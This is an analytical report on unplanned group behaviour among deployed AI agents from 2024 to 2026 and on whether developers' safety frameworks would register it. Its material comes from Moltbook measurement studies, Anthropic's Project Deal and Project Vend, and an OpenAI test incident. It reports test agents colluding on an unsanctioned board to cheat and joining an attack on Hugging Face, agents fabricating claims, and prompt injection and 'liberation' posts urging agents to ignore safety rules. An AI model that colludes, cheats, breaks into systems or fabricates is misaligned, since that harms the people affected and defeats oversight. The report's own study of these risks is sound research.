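# Unexpected group behaviour among deployed AI agents, 2024 to 2026, and whether developers' safety frameworks would have registered it

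## What the episodes are and what a safety framework can notice

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so it can take a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. Between 2024 and 2026, people deployed large numbers of agents where they could affect one another, and some groups of agents did things nobody had planned. In the same period, most leading AI developers published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer finds, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. People disagree about whether those policies missed the group behaviour or were never meant to catch it.

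An agent, unlike a chatbot, works in a loop. The model writes a plan, the software around it carries out the next step (sends the email, runs the code, places the order), the result comes back to the model as new text, and the model revises the plan. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It also cautions that words like "plan" do not imply understanding or intent. An agent plans in the sense that it produces text that would count as planning if a person wrote it.

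### How agents come to meet

An agent is deployed once someone releases it to the public or gives it real work to do. Examples include a bank's customer-service agent, a programmer's coding agent, and a personal agent run at home with OpenClaw, open-source software that works with a model of the user's choice. A major borderline case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not deployed those agents in the ordinary sense, but this report includes the case because the systems they entered were real.

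Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately coordinated their agents outside coding tools, where one agent hands parts of a job to several worker agents. Agents more often interact by accident, when two colleagues' agents edit the same calendar, document or code repository. Consumer agents also use services that companies built for people, so another agent may well answer their emails or support requests.

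Some places where agents meet were built for that purpose. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a classified-ads market in its San Francisco office with agents on both sides of each sale. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-style forum where agents post and humans mostly watch.

Companies have less control over agents in more open settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can inspect or stop any of them. When several companies share a marketplace, each controls only its own agents and relies on common rules for the rest. On the open internet there may be no common rules. The developer of the underlying model can be absent from all of these settings, because one unrelated party may build the agent and another may run the forum where it operates.

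### Group behaviour

Group behaviour is a pattern that arises from agents responding to one another and that cannot be identified by examining any one agent alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' short version of the same study, gives a pricing example that illustrates this.

Suppose two shops sell similar products, and each has an agent set its price, with instructions to earn as much as possible. The first agent raises its price by $1, and the second does the same. The first agent now has a record of its rival matching the increase, so another increase looks safe. After ten rounds, customers pay $10 more. Neither owner asked for a cartel, and the agents never exchanged a message. An inspector who examined either agent alone would find software that follows the market, which is roughly what its owner wanted.

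*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier guide for organisations that run many agents, makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

Group behaviour can be harmless. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that chose between two meaningless options and gradually came to agree, with no reward for agreeing. Whether such a convention is useful depends on what the agents happen to agree on.

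### Unplanned, prompted or broken

An episode is a recorded case of group behaviour that the people running the agents did not plan. The Australian department describes a clear example from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file to be what was left of a real list, and all of them stopped their work to recover it, even though humans repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

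When a person tells an agent to write something strange, such as a forum post announcing a new religion, the result reads just like something the agent wrote spontaneously. This problem is serious enough on Moltbook that *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) is devoted to separating human influence from behaviour that emerged among the agents.

Plain software failure is the other source of confusion. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An agent reconciling a financial-services company's ledger encountered a corrupted value, and its formatting tool failed. The agent retried the correction through more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. The case resembles a runaway exchange, a loop between automated systems that continues without serving any user's purpose. But only one agent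 was involved, and its tool's failure did not depend on any other agent.

Two questions sort most cases. The first is whether the behaviour would continue without the other agents. If it would, it is a single agent's fault and not group behaviour. The second is whether the behaviour would disappear if nobody had given an instruction to produce that particular result. If it would, a person prompted it. The second question is harder to answer because every agent has some instruction from somebody. Anthropic, for instance, planned its office market but not the individual bargains. A person can also start something that a group of agents then carries much further, and such cases are best labelled "mixed".

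### What a safety framework contains

The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, originally proposed such policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

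The companies write these frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median score.

Three parts of a framework could pick up an episode.

The trigger is the condition that obliges the developer to act. It is usually a level of model capability, such as the ability to significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

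A pre-release evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or tendencies. The developer publishes the results in a system card, the report released with the model. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company commits to running tests before deployment whose scores approximate whether the model has reached a new level of risk. *Agents of Chaos (2026)*, reviewing earlier work, reports that tests made of a single question and answer can substantially underestimate risk, because some harmful outcomes appear only over a sequence of exchanges.

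The incident process is how a developer detects, grades, investigates and reports harmful or unexpected events. OpenAI says it might learn of an incident through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, notice from regulators or the press, or reviews of activity on and off its platform. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. The incident process is the only one of the three parts that can start from an event that has already happened and that no one foresaw.

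### When an episode registers

To register, an episode must be picked up by a trigger, an evaluation or an incident process, so that someone at the developer has to consider it. That takes three conditions, all of them necessary:

1. Unit: the event falls within what the framework analyses.
2. Severity: the event meets the framework's threshold of harm or capability.
3. Channel: some route brings the event to the developer.

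The unit condition is a problem because most frameworks analyse models one at a time. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call this approach model-level governance. They argue that miscoordination, conflict and collusion among agents "cannot be assessed by evaluating an AI model in isolation", and that current frameworks do not account for some effects of agents interacting. They want to keep model-level governance and add other kinds. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has its own framework.

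The severity condition is deliberately high. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, and the company says its usage policy and societal impacts research deal with other concerns. The best argument that a framework did not "miss" a small episode is that the developer had assigned small episodes elsewhere. This argument is weaker for an incident process, which may have a lower bar. OpenAI says its incident plan covers more than the events it must report by law. The severity condition therefore has to be checked separately for each part of a framework.

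A made-up forum shows how each condition can fail. It has 300 agents that book travel for their owners, 100 each on models from companies A, B and C. One agent posts a tip: reserve three refundable rooms, then cancel two at the last minute. The tip works, so the others copy it. Before a holiday weekend, every hotel in a small town looks full and turns real guests away. On the final night the agents cancel 600 rooms. At $100 a room, the hotels lose $60,000, even though each agent served its owner quite well.

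Start with the unit. Company A tests its model and finds that it makes sensible, cancellable bookings. B and C find the same. The pattern exists only on the forum, and none of the three frameworks has the forum as its subject. A bigger loss would not settle the matter. Had the damage come to $2 billion, with the story on every front page, A could still reply that its model had crossed no capability threshold and accounted for a third of the bookings. (A critic could answer that a third is a material contribution. Under wording like OpenAI's that would be a real argument.)

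Now suppose that all 300 agents run on A's model, that A's framework does cover groups of agents, and that A's staff read about the cancellations the next morning. The $60,000 loss would still be too small to meet a trigger set at $1 billion, since it is less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. A's incident process might still record the event if its threshold is low enough.

The channel can fail even when the harm is large and the framework covers groups. Suppose B lets anyone download its model and the agents run on their owners' computers, so B has no logs to search. The hotels attribute the loss to a bad weekend, and no journalist connects it with a forum for AI agents. Company A runs its model on its own servers and has records of its hundred agents, but if it checks each agent separately, the activity looks like a hundred customers changing their travel plans.

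### The episodes in order

An episode has to be compared with the framework in force at the time, because frameworks change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The best-documented episodes all happened after twelve companies had published frameworks.

- May 2024: sixteen companies agree in Seoul to write frameworks (not an episode, but the starting point for the comparison).
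- December 2025: agents trade on behalf of Anthropic's employees in the week-long Project Deal, a date that comes from HEAL Security's *Claude AI Agents Close 186 Deals in Anthropic’s Marketplace Experiment*.
- Late January 2026: Moltbook opens, and by 2 February it reports more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026).
- January to February 2026: Moltbook agents converge on community norms and enforce them, as Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet*.
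- May 2026: OpenAI's test agents begin to message one another through Artifactory, a store for software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident.
- Early July 2026: the same report describes agents compromising Artifactory and causing an outage.
- 7 to 13 July 2026: about 1,200 OpenAI test agents use an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and 700 join the attack on Hugging Face, by the count of Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators.
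- Before August 2026, exact date not given: agents in a public experiment hunt for the contact list that never existed.

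## Measurement studies of Moltbook, a social network for agents

Nearly everything on Moltbook is public, so researchers could download it in bulk. The forum opened on 27 January 2026. Within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered, and by 31 January they were posting almost 43,000 times a day, according to *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study by Ning Li of Tsinghua University. Meta bought Moltbook in March.

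Researchers disagree about two things: whether the agents influenced one another, and whether people were behind the posts that made the site famous.

### How an agent comes to post

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, and an OpenClaw agent is largely a folder of text files. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of the site's first twelve days, describes the main ones. SOUL.md sets out the agent's character, MEMORY.md holds a compressed history of what it has done, and HEARTBEAT.md wakes it on a schedule. The agent can read and edit these files. Moltbook supplies another, SKILL.md, with instructions for using the site.

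When the timer fires, the agent loads its files, reads the feed, and may write a post or a comment. Then it stops until the timer fires again. According to Moltbook's file, agents should wait at least four hours between visits. A separate mechanism lets an agent answer straight away when another agent mentions it.

Owners can change nearly all of this. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes, or about 400 sessions per agent in a week. In HEARTBEAT.md, they instructed each agent to begin by checking its notifications and replying to any comments on its posts. An agent with those instructions will look sociable because of the file.

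Moltbook's own instruction file, SKILL.md, also shaped the conversation. It suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day or start a discussion about life as an agent. Ning Li found that only 2.46% of posts closely matched these suggestions, but those posts averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest.

### The first week

Outsiders mostly noticed the strange posts. Agents debated whether they were conscious. One announced the Church of Molt, a crustacean-themed religion with followers called "Crustafarians" and 63 seats for prophets. Others published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, appeared to be inventing a private language, or advertised cryptocurrency tokens. An agent called SHAKEAI promoted a "Constitutional Core" for other agents to adopt. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, called the activity "one of the most incredible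 sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, and a memecoin that benefited from the excitement rose 1,800%.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

The security firm Wiz discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database without logging in. It contained about 1.5 million API keys, the codes that software uses to post as a particular agent. The news site 404 Media found that a person could use the exposed system to post as any agent on the platform. The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook went offline and came back on 3 February with every agent's login reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

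*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people getting around Moltbook's agent verification to post spam in high volume. In Ning Li's data up to 5 February, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests one script was working through a list.

### Eight months of counts

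*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the launch to 6 October 2026. In that time 184,909 agents posted or commented, about 12% of the registered accounts. The number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October the site was still getting roughly 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents.

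Moltbook looks fairly similar to human social networks on most of the measures researchers use for Reddit and Twitter. A few posts attract huge discussions, while most attract hardly any. Interest also fades at a similar rate, with a ten-hour-old post getting new comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post.

Upvotes are the clearest exception. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments as another gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it gets only about six times as many, because upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power of 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes, contentious topics and the author's standing did not explain this, and they leave the cause open.

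It is hard to say how much of Moltbook's resemblance to Reddit comes from the agents, because the two sites have the same layout and both can rank posts by votes. A feed like that will draw attention to a few new posts whether agents or people are reading it.

Agents on Moltbook rarely had back-and-forth conversations. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered 27,269 agents over nine days and found that only 4.1% of interactions were mutual and 88.8% of comments were shallow. Lewis quotes both figures. Other estimates of mutual commenting are lower, at 2.9% in the *MoltNet* study by Feng and colleagues and 1.1% in Ning Li's, which gives 20 to 30% as typical of human networks. Feng and colleagues also found that nearly two thirds of posts got no comments at all. Larger threads contained some back-and-forth. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13% of discussions with at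 least 25 comments consisted entirely of direct replies to the original post. But the chains of replies were short, and as discussions grew, they gained more branches rather than longer chains.

Other studies looked for dangerous content. Ning Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory finding that 2.6% of early content contained prompt injection, which is text designed to make any agent that reads it follow the writer's orders. Jiang and colleagues classified 44,411 posts from the first five days by topic and toxicity. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the toxicity was concentrated in political and economic discussions. It also says that the attacks Zhang and colleagues found included "liberation" rhetoric, which encourages agents to ignore their safety rules.

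Manik and Wang studied risky instruction sharing, in which one agent's post tells others to do something. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, such posts were significantly more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. This is encouraging, but we cannot tell from these warnings whether any agent followed the instructions.

### Did the agents change one another?

Feng and colleagues argue that they did. Their dataset covers 148,335 agents and about a million posts from 27 January to 28 February.

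To identify norms, researchers grouped similar posts within each of 189 forums and used a language model to judge whether each group showed a clear convention. The model found at least one in 130 of the forums. The researchers then looked for enforcement in how agents responded to a wave of spam. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts in a token-trading format called mbc-20, which made up 96% of that day's posts. In forums unrelated to tokens, agents wrote 886 posts discussing the spam, of which 305 were complaints. Some of the complaints came from forums the spam had never reached.

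To study rewards, the researchers calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. Among the agents with the highest total scores, the share was about 60%. Agents' posts also became less similar to their stated personas after their most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, and 71% of the 9,214 agents tested showed a drop.

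Li, Li and Zhou (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, describing the agents as having "interaction without influence".

Their reward test takes a run of an agent's posts, for example ten, and picks out the highest-scoring 30% and the lowest-scoring 30%. It then checks whether the next ten posts are closer in meaning to the successful ones and further from the failures. Suppose the agent's distance from its successful posts falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and its distance from the failures rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Its "net progress" is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, a sign that it is learning from votes. To see how much progress would appear by chance, they shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and almost matched the shuffled ones.

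They ran a similar test on comments, comparing an agent's posts before and after it commented on another post to see whether its writing became more similar to that post. As a baseline, they used random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Again, they found no visible effect.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. An agent that posted twice as often after a popular post but never changed its subject would count as responsive in Feng and colleagues' study and unresponsive in Li, Li and Zhou's.

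A more serious problem is that Feng and colleagues had no comparison group for their reward tests, and some of their effect would appear even if votes did nothing. If an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its posts, an agent with two posts will have, on average, a quarter of them after the best one, and an agent with a hundred will have almost half. Agents with high total scores have presumably posted more, so part of their advantage comes from the number of posts alone. That can't explain a share above a half, such as 60%, but the launch crowd may have given more votes to early posts, which would also raise the share.

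The movement away from personas has a similar problem. Feng and colleagues found that agents drifted from their personas during their first week, whatever votes they got, so agents would tend to match their personas less "after" than "before" in any case. The spam could add to this apparent drift. An agent that wrote about philosophy in January and traded tokens on 9 February would seem to have abandoned its persona, but most likely its owner told it to trade tokens.

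The teams also studied different agents. With runs of ten posts, the vote test needs at least 20 posts from an agent and the comment test needs about 40, but the average agent in *MoltNet* wrote seven. Li, Li and Zhou therefore tested the agents that posted most, and found that these agents changed least. Their paper is dated 19 February, so it covers at most 23 days.

Average similarity can also miss small borrowings, such as one that Lewis traces. On the morning of 29 January, an agent called AI-Noon, which assisted a Muslim household in Singapore, used the Arabic terms *ikhlas* (sincere practice) and *riya* (practice for show) in a comment. That evening it commented on a post by eudaemon_0, an agent that wrote mostly about security. Within hours, eudaemon_0 was using both terms to discuss whether it became itself or only performed itself each time its files loaded. This borrowing looks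 real, but two new words would barely shift the average meaning of 20 posts.

Li, Li and Zhou have the better evidence on rewards, because they checked their result against chance. On norms, the complaints about spam are hard to explain unless agents were reading and reacting to one another's posts, which is a mild form of group behaviour. But an agent can object to a feed full of token posts without being lastingly changed by it.

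### How forums acquired a character

If individual agents hardly changed, it may seem odd that forums had conventions at all. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, offer a good explanation. They followed 42 specialised forums within a 100-day archive of 3.1 million posts. The vocabularies of different forums grew steadily further apart, with the average gap between them rising by about a third. In 12 of the forums, posts became significantly more alike over time. (In eight, including the large forum for introductions, they became significantly less alike.)

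Yet agents that stayed a long time did not change how they wrote. New agents arrived already sounding like the forum they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active for longer. Posts close to a forum's typical content also scored higher. A forum can therefore develop a strong character even if none of its members adapt to it.

Li, Han and colleagues assume that Moltbook agents lack lasting memory of their own past, which conflicts with OpenClaw's use of a memory file. The sorting result does not depend on that assumption. However, it is unclear whether the agents or their owners do the sorting, since an owner often chooses an agent's interests and can switch the agent off.

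It is less clear how firmly the conventions held. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tested whether the use of 50 common words persisted over time in each of 20 forums. None of the 20 results was statistically significant, but 19 of the p-values were below 0.5, where chance alone would put about 10. Word use may have persisted in all the forums, but too weakly for any single test to detect.

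### The later months

Most of the early studies stop in February. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million posts and comments up to 15 June. It examines whether the agents were becoming repetitive, concentrating on 30,076 that ran on a regular schedule.

The study measures the difference in meaning between two texts on a scale where 0 is identical and unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Within a single week, a typical Reddit user's posts differed from one another by 0.79, and a typical agent's by 0.49. The agent's figure fell by about 0.013 a week over its first month. Convergence between agents was much weaker. On average, they moved closer to their nearest neighbours by 0.0024 a week, and only 45% of the agents tracked for at least four weeks moved closer at all.

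This narrowing is compatible with the finding by Li, Han and colleagues that the platform as a whole became more diverse, since each agent's posts can become more alike while different agents' posts grow further apart. It is less clear that the narrowing is group behaviour. An agent that keeps rereading its own memory file might become repetitive without any contact with other agents, and an agent with a narrow job will post about a narrow range of things.

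Lai and colleagues also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, which few other studies had done. Most were people whose agents stood out. One had given his agent a narrow interest in food affordability, then widened it to finance when the replies became repetitive. Another complained of "agents writing about agents for agents writing about agents". In the survey, 94% had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. Roughly two thirds also believed that other agents' reactions had influenced their agent quite a bit or a great deal. This is only the owners' impression, and it is hard to reconcile with the null results from February, but owners can see their agents' files, unlike outside researchers.

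### Telling people from timers

The owners' habits bear on the other dispute, about who wrote the famous posts. Ning Li tried to settle it with timing. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who tells it to post right now will break the rhythm. The method works like this:

1. List the times of an agent's posts, leaving out comments, since agents often comment in reaction to others.
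2. Work out the gaps between consecutive posts.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. This gives the coefficient of variation, a measure of how uneven the gaps are.
4. Label the agent autonomous if the coefficient is below 0.5 and human-influenced if it is above 1.0. Treat anything in between as ambiguous.

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation below 0.2, so it counts as autonomous. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours also average 4 hours, but their coefficient is above 1.5, so the agent counts as human-influenced.

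Ning Li applied this method to the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of 55,932 in the data, and labelled 15.3% autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced. Li then found the earliest post on each of six viral themes, checked the label of the agent that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage. Li reasoned that because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, a theme that depended on their effort should shrink.

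| Theme | First agent's timing | Share before and after the outage | Ning Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | Human origin |
| Hostile manifestos | Ambiguous | 0.43%, then 0.06% | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Down by a factor of 2.5 | Human origin |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 17.2%, then 4.4% | Moltbook's own suggestion |
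| Secret languages | Unclassified | 0.75%, then 0.48% | Mixed |

Ning Li concludes that humans probably staged the religion, the manifestos and the claims of consciousness through agents. Li stresses that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the first agents had a timing label. Only 15.3% of all labelled agents counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about 51% of the time.

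### How the timing method goes wrong

Moltbook's agents could read the feed without posting, so an agent could fail the test with no person involved. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts on only half of its visits, at random, has a coefficient of about 0.7, which is too high for the autonomous label. In general, if an agent posts with probability p on each visit, its coefficient is the square root of 1 − p, so it has to post on more than three quarters of its visits to pass.

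The outage causes a bigger problem. Take an agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one gap of 44 hours while the site is down. With 30 normal gaps and one long one, its coefficient is about 1.3, so the most punctual agent imaginable counts as human-influenced. Ning Li's description of the calculation, in the 7 February version of *The Moltbook Illusion*, has no step for removing the outage. (The study gives the length as 44 hours, but its start and end times are about 68 hours apart, which would make the distortion worse.)

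This undermines the main check on the method. Ning Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, and takes this as proof that human-operated agents came back first. But any agent that posted before the outage and again just after it has a long gap in its record, and that gap alone could produce the result. When Li instead scored agents within short windows, 47.9% of those active from 3 to 6 February were classed as autonomous. Li attributes this to timer-driven agents coming back first, which contradicts the earlier explanation.

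The other checks gave weaker results in the later version of the paper. In the 7 February version, agents with irregular timing were more likely to belong to throwaway Twitter accounts and to post promotional material. In the 12 February version, which used more days of data and stricter rules, neither link was significant. The share of agents labelled autonomous also fell from 26.5% to 15.3%.

There is direct evidence that heavily automated agents can act at irregular intervals. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing, even though their median gaps were under four minutes. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures may include comments, which Ning Li deliberately excludes, so they do not refute the method outright. Lewis lists some ordinary causes of irregular timing: a mention that wakes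 the agent early, a posting rate limit, a closed laptop, or an owner who has run out of credit with the model's provider. In *Behavioral Determinants*, the researchers restarted stalled sessions by hand, which disrupts an agent's timing without dictating what it writes.

Ning Li traces the consciousness theme to a post of 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and treats its sophistication as a sign of careful human composition. But language models can easily write such posts. The post also appears to be one that Lewis cites, "Error Correction is Everywhere", by an agent called Dominus. That night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could have typed it.

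The agent eudaemon_0 sometimes posted long comments within thousandths of a second of each other. Lewis argues that such timing rules out a human puppeteer. It does rule out a person typing each comment, but not a person who told the agent what to talk about. The agent's main subject was trust between agents, and its job was to build a security tool for agents on behalf of its owner.

Regular timing does not rule out human influence either. An owner can write "promote my church" in SOUL.md, and the agent can then post about it on a schedule. *When Agents Talk* compares a Moltbook agent to a "programmable persona" for this reason. A person may write a post, tell an agent to post on some subject, or set up an agent months in advance with a lasting interest in that subject. Ning Li's method could at best detect people who step in at irregular times, and it provides little information about how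 owners set up their agents.

The shrinking themes are also weak evidence, since a theme's share of posts can fall because other posts increased. Keywords can also badly mislead, as the cryptocurrency figures show. The subject became less common after the outage in Ning Li's count, but Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 token posts on 9 February alone, more than the 226,938 posts in Ning Li's entire dataset up to 10 February. Ning Li searched for words like "crypto" and "memecoin", but the mbc-20 posts were mostly short strings of code, which such a search can miss.

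People probably started much of the famous material. The exposed keys, invented screenshots and spam accounts make that plausible even without evidence from timing. But the evidence is not strong enough to say confidently who started any particular theme. Crustafarianism is best labelled mixed, because a person may well have thought of it and agents could then have taken it up because they found it in the feed.

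### What a post is evidence of

Moltbook's records show that an account published certain words at a certain time. They are good evidence for patterns in text, such as complaints about spam or forums with distinct vocabularies, but even a study of these patterns has to assume that the accounts are run by agents, as they appear to be. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) says that it did not check whether all its accounts were non-human. Lai and colleagues note that Moltbook keeps no record of whether a person drafted or edited a post.

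Posts are much weaker evidence of what agents did elsewhere. On 4 February SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its Constitutional Core, and six minutes later eudaemon_0 replied that this was a fabrication. A researcher who had collected only the first post could have recorded a political union between the two agents. Li, Li and Zhou posted questions asking agents to name the site's influential users, and the answers relied on invented references.

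The same caution applies to alarming stories. In a post on the site on 30 January, eudaemon_0 listed three security incidents. According to the list, one agent had discovered that it could access its owner's passwords and login keys, another had accidentally deleted its own memory, and a third had posted a destructive computer command disguised as self-help advice. Anyone could check the third incident by reading that agent's post, but confirming the other two would require logs from the computers where they are said to have happened.

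## First-hand reports of agents trading with one another

Few people have published first-hand accounts of agents trading with each other, although a trade is easier to verify than a forum post because goods or money change hands. The two most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which ran both trials mainly among its own staff. The best-known public cases involve cryptocurrency.

### Project Deal

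For Project Deal, its office market, Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers went into that agent's instructions.

The market ran in Slack, the company's messaging system. Software picked agents at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language and could not consult their owners. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

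Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same employees and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one version was real, and the employees learned which one only after completing a survey. In that version, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

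The two mixed versions show whether a stronger model gets better terms. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

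The price estimates compare the same item across versions, so they do not depend on who had nicer things to sell. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The median price of an item was only $12, so a couple of dollars is a fairly large difference. (Opus agents may also have found better opportunities, in which case these figures overstate their bargaining skill.)

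Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap probably exaggerates the effect of having a weaker buyer. Anthropic estimates that a weaker buyer pays $2.45 more for the same item, so much of the remaining $3.10 could come from differences in the goods sold.

The owners' instructions mattered less than the model. Owners who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less, and their items were not significantly more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, mostly because these owners had named higher asking prices in the interview.

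### Did people notice the weaker agent?

People apparently saw little difference in fairness between deals made by Opus agents and deals made by Haiku agents. The survey showed them the results of all four versions and asked them to rate individual deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

In the survey, people also ranked the four versions by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, but this test could easily have missed a real preference. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. If 61% of people in general preferred Opus, as in this sample, a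 test of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six.

The price gap comes from interaction, because two agents settled each price and neither had to malfunction. A Haiku agent that sells a broken bike for $38 looks competent until you compare the other sale. But Anthropic was looking for such a gap, so this was not an unplanned episode. No one lost money, because every deal a Haiku agent made was hypothetical.

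Most of the oddities in the real market had simpler causes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. This was a single agent's mistake, made after a short interview. Another bought itself 19 ping-pong balls because its owner had told it to buy itself something. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and during the discussion one of them claimed to have been busy moving house. It made this up without any help from the other agent. The negotiation continued, and the outing took place.

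### Project Vend's shopkeeper and manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much longer trial. In the first phase, a single Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager. The manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel.

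The two agents served human customers and did not trade with each other. Claudius asked Seymour to approve financial decisions, so the trial is more useful as a test of whether one agent can supervise another than as an example of agents trading.

Anthropic introduced Seymour partly to stop Claudius giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many.

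Neither agent had instructions to replace discounts with refunds. The practice developed over hundreds of requests and approvals between them, so in that sense it was a joint result, but a single agent with the power to issue refunds might well have done the same. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and the second agent mostly failed to correct a fault that the first already had.

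The onion contract was a similar failure. An engineer asked to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour enthusiastically proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Claudius did not object. A second employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

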